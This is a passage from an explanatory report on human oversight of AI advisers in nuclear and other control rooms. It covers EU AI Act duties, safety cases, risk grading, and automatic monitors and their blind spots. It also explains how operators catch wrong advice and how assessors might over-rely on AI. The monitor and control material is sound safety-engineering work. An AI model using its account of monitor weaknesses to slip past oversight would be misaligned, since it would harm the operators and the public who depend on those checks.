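The Act's categories determine whether these duties apply to a particular control room. Its list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management and operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, so Article 14 can apply to a grid control room. Chemical plants are not on the list, but AI built into their machinery may come under the Act through product rules.

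The original text of the EU AI Act, reprinted in SpringLex's *Article 108 Amendments to Regulation (EU) 2018/1139* (2024), defines a safety component as a component that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. An AI system that disconnects overloaded lines would clearly qualify. TenneT's GridOptions is a harder case, because it plans ahead and an operator carries out the switching. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. Its preamble says that the definition of a safety component is crucial and needs to be targeted. A grid company should therefore check its tools against the amended wording.

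The amendment also delayed the duties for the listed high-risk uses, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay was meant to ensure that companies had the technical standards before they had to comply. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* (2026), less than a week before the original deadline.

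Under the 2024 text, the duties apply to a system already in service when they take effect only if its design later changes significantly. For a learned model, whether they apply may depend on whether retraining counts as such a change.

Aviation has separate rules. Under the amended wording in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026), lawmakers must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when they write aviation rules on AI safety components. Those requirements include Article 14 but not Article 26, which is in a different part of the Act, so the aviation rules will need their own requirements for the competence and authority of the people who oversee the system.

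### The code for autonomous ships

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous ships. The IMO's announcement, *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew*, describes a voluntary code for cargo ships that took effect on 1 July. The code sets goals instead of prescribing equipment, and ships should meet the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that the IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032, after a period of gathering experience.

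The code covers both remotely operated and autonomous ships, even if they have crew on board. NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, based on an advanced draft of the code, reports that an autonomous ship is one whose systems are designed and proved to be controlled without human assistance or interaction. That definition does not specify who is responsible for the ship. In 2023 an IMO working group agreed that every such ship should have a human master, who does not have to be on board but should be able to intervene when necessary.

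### What the rules assume about people

Nuclear and aviation practice differ on whether human error can be quantified. American nuclear analysts estimate it with methods such as SPAR-H. European guidance for flight decks treats the probability of crew error as impossible to predict, and calls for designs that make errors less likely and easier to recover from. The nuclear approach would let an assessor compare a crew with and without an AI adviser, but research has not yet produced the numbers needed. The aviation approach avoids false precision, but it cannot show whether supervision removes more errors than it adds.

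The three nuclear regulators say that nobody can yet quantify an AI component's chance of failure, whereas EASA asks developers who need a numerical safety assessment to derive a conservative estimate from the model's measured performance. Such an estimate can hold only for the conditions in which the developer measured performance, so EASA also asks in its concept paper for monitoring that detects when inputs fall outside the system's intended range.

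Article 14 assumes that people will correct the system if its provider gives them the right information and controls, but it requires no test of whether they do. NUREG-0711, by contrast, assumes that a design that is good on paper may still fail in use, so it requires tests with crews in a simulator. EASA's level 3A depends on the machine detecting its own difficulty and raising an alert in time, whereas the alert at Tempe came too late.

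### Responsibility without the means to intervene

Critics object that a duty to oversee can leave operators answerable for errors they had no real chance of stopping. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Two of her main cases were Three Mile Island and Air France 447. Adelard's term "liability sink" describes the same problem.

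In 2022 the policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty systems. He wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works before relying on it.

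The legal aftermath of Tempe supports this criticism in part. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash, so the operator did have the means to intervene, but the agency had also criticised Uber's safety arrangements.

Regulators accept much of the objection. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) wrote that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It advised authorities to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations, how alerts and override work, and who remains responsible when automation is advanced. Nuclear regulators respond by having conventional systems limit what the AI can do, so that the operator is not the only barrier. Article 26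 addresses a different part of the criticism by requiring that operators have authority, which they lack if managers punish them for rejecting advice.

EASA could make the problem worse by suggesting that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. This saves effort when the verification is real, such as when an engineer recalculates a result by another method. But it also gives companies a reason to appoint a nominal checker, because claiming that a person verifies everything may cost less than qualifying the tool. An authority would have to test the checker as carefully as it would have tested the software.

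According to a blog summary, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), EASA's draft for level 3 describes "delegated oversight", in which an independent system replaces the person overseeing the AI. Remote operators would then not have to answer for decisions they could not follow. But this is hard to reconcile with Article 14, which requires that natural persons be able to oversee the system. Delegated oversight would also require separate evidence that the independent system does not fail on the same cases as the AI it monitors.

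None of these texts states what share of an AI system's errors an operator must be able to catch, or how quickly. A single figure for every plant would make little sense because the share that makes supervision worthwhile varies by system and crew. But a regulator can require each applicant to set its own figure and test whether crews meet it. That figure could be one of the pass marks already used under NUREG-0711.

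## How a safety case for joint human and AI control is argued

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. In Britain the company that runs a nuclear site writes the case, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assesses it. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) explains that British law mostly sets goals and leaves the company to decide how to meet them. A company could therefore propose an AI adviser for its control room even if no rule mentions one, but it would have to show that the risk was tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

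Two reports that Adelard wrote for ONR in March 2026 discuss how to argue a safety case for joint human and AI control. An AI component cannot yet match the reliability of conventional software, so a company using one has to justify the whole arrangement of equipment and people around it. According to Adelard, the company could claim that the plant can tolerate any output from the AI, that other equipment or people will stop the AI's errors before they cause harm, or that the remaining errors are acceptable because the AI removes larger risks. Most real cases would combine these claims.

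### Grading the risk

Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) grades AI systems in two tables. The first is based only on the system's authority. It rates informative and advisory systems as low risk, limited control as medium and full autonomy as high. The second is based on how far a failure would affect the plant's safety functions, such as shutting down or cooling the reactor, and whether anyone would detect it.

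| | No impact on safety functions | Minor impact | Significant impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detectable failures** | Low | Low | Medium |
| **Undetectable failures** | Low | Medium | High |

A failure counts as detectable if a conventional monitor or a person would probably notice it immediately or soon after. An undetectable failure is often a plausible wrong answer, which may go unnoticed until it starts to harm other plant systems.

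The same system can have different grades in the two tables. A system that advises on emergency cooling is low risk in the first table because it only advises, but high risk in the second if its errors are hard to detect. Adelard warned that even an informative or advisory system could pose a high risk if it might mislead operators about critical operations. A company would be wise to use the higher grade.

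Neither table includes how often the AI fails, which Adelard thought might be too hard to estimate. An adviser that is wrong once in 50 uses therefore gets the same grade as one wrong once in 5,000. The tables can help a company decide how much evidence to collect, but they can't replace a calculation of risk.

### Four stages of deployment

Adelard proposed introducing AI in four stages:

1. Systems with little or no direct effect on safety functions, such as a tool that predicts when equipment will need maintenance.
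2. Systems that affect safety but that simple limits and monitors can contain, such as a controller whose output conventional equipment caps.
3. Systems that are hard to monitor but whose failures the plant can tolerate, for example because it has a safe state to fall back on.
4. Safety-critical systems, which the company would have to restrict, perhaps by ruling out full autonomy without effective human supervision. It would also have to show that the AI removes more risk than it adds.

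Including tools that draw operators' attention to particular alarms in the first stage also seems too lenient for a control room. A crew could overlook an alarm that the tool did not highlight, much as readers in breast screening overlooked unmarked cancers. Adelard required a solid argument that first-stage systems cannot interfere with safety, but that argument would be difficult to make for an alarm tool that a crew uses during an upset.

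The research plan behind these stages has three overlapping phases. Adelard expected companies to be able to justify using AI in control rooms in the third phase, three to ten years out (roughly 2029 to 2036). It judged that the British nuclear industry was still early in the first phase. The pace, it said, would depend on how much the industry wanted to use AI and how fast research moved. More capable models alone may not speed this up much, because the plan also depends on better methods of hazard analysis and more evidence about how people work with AI.

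### Resting the safety claim on conventional systems

Andreas Bye (2026) argued in *AI and Operational Boundaries* that where conventional systems work alongside an AI system, the safety claim may rest on the conventional systems and not on the AI. His example was a machine-learning controller that maintained the level in a tank at a chemical plant, where a classic controller could not be used. A nuclear plant could restrict such a controller's inputs and outputs, test it for that one task, and rely on separate safety systems if the controller failed.

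This approach avoids having to prove that the AI is reliable enough, which nobody can yet do. Bye noted that AI engineers may be satisfied with correct answers 94 per cent of the time, but nuclear process control needs failure rates thousands of times lower.

The AI's reliability still matters, because its errors can make the safety systems act more often. Suppose a protection system fails once in 10,000 demands and is needed once every two years. An unprotected fault would then occur about once in 20,000 years. If bad advice from the AI doubled the number of demands, such a fault would occur about once in 10,000 years, even though the protection system was no less reliable.

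Operators can also link the AI to the protection system through their actions. An AI adviser with no electrical connection to the emergency pumps could still persuade a crew to reduce the pumps' flow, a step the operators at Three Mile Island took without any AI advice. A claim that the two systems are independent therefore has to cover what operators might do on the AI's advice as well as the wiring.

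Bye wanted human oversight of any AI in the control loop, and thought designers should decide the operator's role at the start and test it in simulated conditions.

### Monitors and who takes over

A nuclear plant's condenser can illustrate how people and equipment might contain an AI adviser's errors. The condenser turns steam from the turbine back into water under a vacuum. If the vacuum becomes too weak, the turbine stops automatically, and at high power the reactor normally shuts down too. Suppose the vacuum is weakening and an AI adviser must work out whether air is leaking in or a pump is delivering too little cooling water.

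Adelard described three kinds of automatic monitor for such a system. An environment monitor checks that the inputs are within the range in which the system is known to work. It could easily detect an off-scale temperature reading, but an unfamiliar combination of normal readings is much harder to recognise. Software that looks for unfamiliar inputs has to learn what is familiar from the training data, so it may share the adviser's blind spots. Adelard advised against relying on it heavily.

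A health monitor looks for signs of uncertainty inside the model, such as a low confidence score, so it usually depends on the model it is meant to check.

A behaviour monitor compares the output with fixed limits. For example, it could block advice to increase the turbine's load while the vacuum was weakening, without identifying the cause. This makes it the most useful of the three for an adviser, but it would not block a wrong diagnosis that led to advice within the limits.

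When a monitor detects a problem, something else, usually a person, has to take over from the AI. If conventional software could do the job, the plant would probably have used it from the start. The crew therefore receives the cases the AI could not handle, which is the difficulty Bainbridge described.

Handover is easier with an AI adviser than with an autonomous controller because the crew already has the controls. The adviser only has to withdraw its advice, but the display must show whether it has found no fault or can no longer assess the plant. On Air France 447, when the stall warning fell silent, it was unclear whether the stall had ended or the system could no longer detect it.

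### How an operator catches an error

Suppose the adviser diagnoses an air leak and recommends starting a spare vacuum pump, when the actual fault is a failing cooling-water pump. Starting the vacuum pump is allowed, so no monitor flags it, and the operators have to catch the error. Adelard divided error handling into steps, and the table applies the main ones to a control room.

| Step | Display and log | Authority | Time | Competence |
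|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing a problem | Plant readings next to the advice, with AI output clearly labelled | To question advice without proof | Enough to look at more than the advice | Knowing how the plant should respond |
| Confirming the error | The readings the adviser used, and at least one it did not | To delay acting on the advice | Enough for an independent check | Diagnosing the fault unaided |
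| Limiting harm | The adviser's status and procedures that work without it | To reject the advice and reduce power | Less than the plant takes to reach a limit | Practised manual response |
| Finding the cause | A log of inputs, outputs, model version and operators' actions | To take the adviser out of service and call in its developers | Hours or days | Knowledge of both the plant and the model |
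| Correcting | A record of changes and tests, and an earlier version to restore | To approve a change to the model or plant | Days to months | Retraining and testing models, and briefing crews |

In Adelard's list, finding the cause comes before limiting harm. The table reverses this order because a crew often has to stabilise the plant before anyone knows why the adviser was wrong.

In the example, the operator starts the vacuum pump and notices that the vacuum does not recover. The flow meter shows normal cooling-water flow, but the water is leaving the condenser unusually warm. Reduced flow would cause that but an air leak would not, so the operator concludes that the advice was wrong. The crew starts a standby cooling pump and reduces the turbine's load. Engineers later find from the log that the flow meter had drifted and given the adviser a false reading. They recalibrate it and add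 an automatic check that compares flow with temperature, which may be a better remedy than retraining the model.

The crew may have little time to recover from wrong advice. Suppose the turbine will stop 12 minutes after the first alarm. The operator takes one minute to follow the advice, five to see that it has not worked, two to check the temperatures and three to restore the cooling, which leaves one minute to spare. If the display had shown the water temperature next to the advice, the operator might have rejected the advice at once and saved most of the first six minutes.

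Adelard wanted operators to challenge the AI when they felt it necessary, even if an investigation then found no error. Managers have to accept these false alarms, because operators who expect criticism for them will stop raising doubts. The person who notices a problem may need someone else to fix it, so the plant needs a quick way for staff to report problems. A night-shift operator who cannot reach the developer should at least be able to switch off the AI adviser.

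### A worked safety case

Suppose a company wants to install an AI adviser at one reactor to help the crew with abnormal conditions that arise before the protection system has to act. The adviser lists likely causes and points to an existing procedure, but it cannot operate any equipment. If the reactor shuts down, the adviser stops giving advice and the crew uses the ordinary emergency procedures.

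The top claim might be that using the adviser in these conditions keeps the plant's risk tolerable and ALARP. Six sub-claims could support the safety part of that claim.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs are bounded | Tests showing that the adviser can display only approved procedures, and that conventional software blocks any whose starting conditions the plant does not meet | An approved procedure can still be wrong for the fault |
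| The protection system is independent | Separate sensors, power and software, and an analysis of how operators could defeat protection on the AI's advice | The crew connects the two systems |
| Operators can notice errors in time | For each fault, a list of readings that would contradict a wrong diagnosis, and the time before the plant reaches a limit | Nobody can list every error |
| People and AI perform well together even when the advice is bad | Joint activity testing with licensed crews, some of them working unaided for comparison | Scripted errors may differ from real ones |
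| Crews keep their skills | Scored diagnoses without the adviser, beginning before the company installs it | A slow decline could take years to detect |
| The company controls updates | A model that does not learn in service, full retesting of each new version and the ability to restore the old one | Changes in the plant can make old tests out of date |

The company also needs evidence about the model, including evidence that its training data are relevant, trustworthy and sufficient. British practice requires evidence of good development and an independent assessment. Adelard found both harder to provide for AI, because good practice is still changing and assessors can do little more than test a complex model from the outside. Such evidence can support the six sub-claims but not replace them.

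Testing how crews handle wrong advice would take a lot of simulator time. Suppose the company wants to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that crews reject at least 90 per cent of wrong advice. It would need 29 runs with wrong advice and no failures, because crews that rejected exactly 90 per cent would pass such a test only about 5 per cent of the time (0.9²⁹ = 0.047). If crews failed once, the company would need 46 such runs in total. To keep crews from expecting errors, it might give wrong advice in only one run in ten, which would bring the total to at least 290 runs. Repeated runs by the same few crews would be weaker evidence than runs by many different crews.

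Bye suggested what he called a wild idea, an AI that randomly gives operators good and bad advice to keep them active and in practice. This could work in a simulator, but in a live control room it would add errors when they could do the most harm. It would also teach operators to distrust the system, as Bainbridge warned artificial errors do.

The weakest claim is that operators can notice errors in time. The simulator tests can include only errors that someone thought of, and some real errors may leave no sign. If a quarter of the adviser's errors leave no sign and crews reject 90 per cent of the rest, they stop about 68 per cent of all errors. In the condenser example, the operator caught the error because the water temperature contradicted the flow meter. Without that second reading, even a skilled operator might have kept looking for an air leak.

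The company could add independent sensors, and it could also make the case depend less on the claim that operators will catch the adviser's errors. One way is to assume that the crew follows any wrong advice the adviser is able to give, then check whether the plant stays within safe limits. If the plant does, the operators' ability to catch errors adds protection, but the safety argument does not depend on it. Otherwise, the company is relying on its least certain evidence and should restrict the adviser further.

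### Why the adviser must also be useful

The company must reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means reducing it until further reduction would cost grossly more than it gains. Showing that the AI is harmless is not enough because, as Adelard pointed out, if every permitted output is safe, a random number generator would be equally safe. The company must also compare the AI with other ways of reducing risk, including conventional tools.

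In an invented example, crews misdiagnose 40 of every 1,000 abnormal conditions. An AI adviser would reduce that to 30, but better alarm filtering and clearer procedures would reduce it to 28 and cost less. The company should make those improvements first, then assess what the adviser would add. If it would reduce the number only from 28 to 27 while introducing errors that are harder to detect, the case for it is weak. The formaldehyde experiment suggests that this comparison matters in practice, since filtering the alarms may have helped most with the hardest fault.

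Adelard thought a system that offered only marginal benefits on some inputs was unlikely to be ALARP, particularly if it introduced significant new hazards. But a company can also count benefits outside the control room. ONR expects companies to consider risks and benefits over the system's whole life. For example, an AI system that kept workers out of radioactive areas might be justified even if it was no more accurate than they were.

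People want AI because it can handle situations that nobody has written rules for. If a company restricts its AI adviser to tested conditions and approved procedures, the adviser may do little that a conventional program could not. Both of Adelard's reports acknowledged this problem.

Limits on an AI system remove less of its benefit when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. Adelard's example is testing the system's planned actions in a simulation of the plant before using them. The AI can then fail often without causing harm, provided the simulation is accurate and there is time to run it. The condenser adviser has a similar advantage, because choosing among many procedures is difficult but checking whether the plant meets one procedure's starting conditions is simple. The crew still has to confirm the diagnosis, because that check cannot do so.

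The company could also relax the limits as it gains experience. ONR suggested starting with stricter controls and removing those that prove unnecessary. But a good record in routine operation is weak evidence of good performance during unfamiliar faults, so the company should relax limits only after tests on difficult cases. If the limits that the safety case requires make an adviser useless, the plant should use a conventional tool instead.

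### What the regulator's sandbox found

ONR's April 2026 report gives the results of a seven-month "sandbox" in which regulators and nuclear companies worked through draft safety cases together. They studied AI that examines X-ray images of welds and AI that characterises and sorts nuclear waste. Each system did a single task and stopped learning after training.

ONR found no fundamental reason the approach would be incompatible with existing regulation. Whether a particular system could meet the safety requirements would depend on its detailed design and use. The report is not a formal regulatory position, and its examples did not include a control room. ONR's announcement went further and said the project had demonstrated that a wider range of AI uses "can be pursued safely", but workshops on draft cases cannot demonstrate this.

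The participants organised each case around three claims: the company had defined the system's requirements well enough, the system met them at first, and it would continue to meet them. In the worked case for the condenser adviser, the sub-claims about skills and updates support the third claim. ONR recognised that relying on AI could erode staff's skills and awareness, especially where people made the final decision or had to act when the AI was unavailable.

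In the weld example, errors could escape the human check. The AI would sort the images into those with defects and those without. A radiographer would review every image with a defect serious enough to need action, but only a sample of the images that the AI had cleared. If the sample were one in 20, the radiographer would see only about 5 per cent of the images in which the AI had missed a defect. The target was to detect 90 per cent of serious defects with 95 per cent confidence, the industry's existing standard.

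In the waste-sorting example, the AI identified about 80 per cent of the relevant items. People using the existing process of careful inspection and a radiation check had put no items in the wrong category. The companies wanted AI to speed up the work without losing that accuracy. AI can hardly improve on a record of no errors, so the case for it would have to rest on other benefits, such as a lower radiation dose to workers.

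ONR said that not every change to a system needs complete retesting and wanted a way to decide which changes do, while Adelard expected any change to the training data or process to require complete retesting of the model. These positions are compatible if a company treats a new display font differently from a newly trained model. However, changing the wording of the advice could affect how crews respond.

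### When the assessors use AI

The people who assess a safety case may also rely too much on AI. Adelard listed helping to write or analyse safety documents among the early, low-risk uses of language models, but warned that unchecked outputs could have serious consequences. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, argued that regulators should hold their own reviews to the human factors discipline they expect of nuclear companies.

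Assessors have months to check an AI system's work, compared with the minutes a crew may have, but Stein warned that reviewers who find a tool reliable may gradually stop reading the underlying evidence, and that each may assume a colleague has checked it. In one experiment he cited, teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that automation had failed to flag. Direct evidence from nuclear reviews is still scarce, so he relied mainly on evidence from medicine and aviation. In a medical experiment, accurate AI advice raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points.

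For conclusions that matter to safety, Stein recommended that a qualified reviewer make an initial assessment before seeing the AI's output. Regulators should also make a named person responsible for each judgement, have staff do some reviews without AI, and insert deliberate errors to see whether reviewers find them. These measures resemble the ones a plant would use with its operators, and most have the same weakness of taking time that the AI was supposed to save.

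An AI tool could confirm that a company had provided evidence for all six sub-claims in the condenser case but miss that a seventh was needed. If the company had used the same model to write the case, the model might miss the same point twice. Assessors would be more likely to spot the omission if they listed the necessary claims themselves before reading the company's case or the AI's review.
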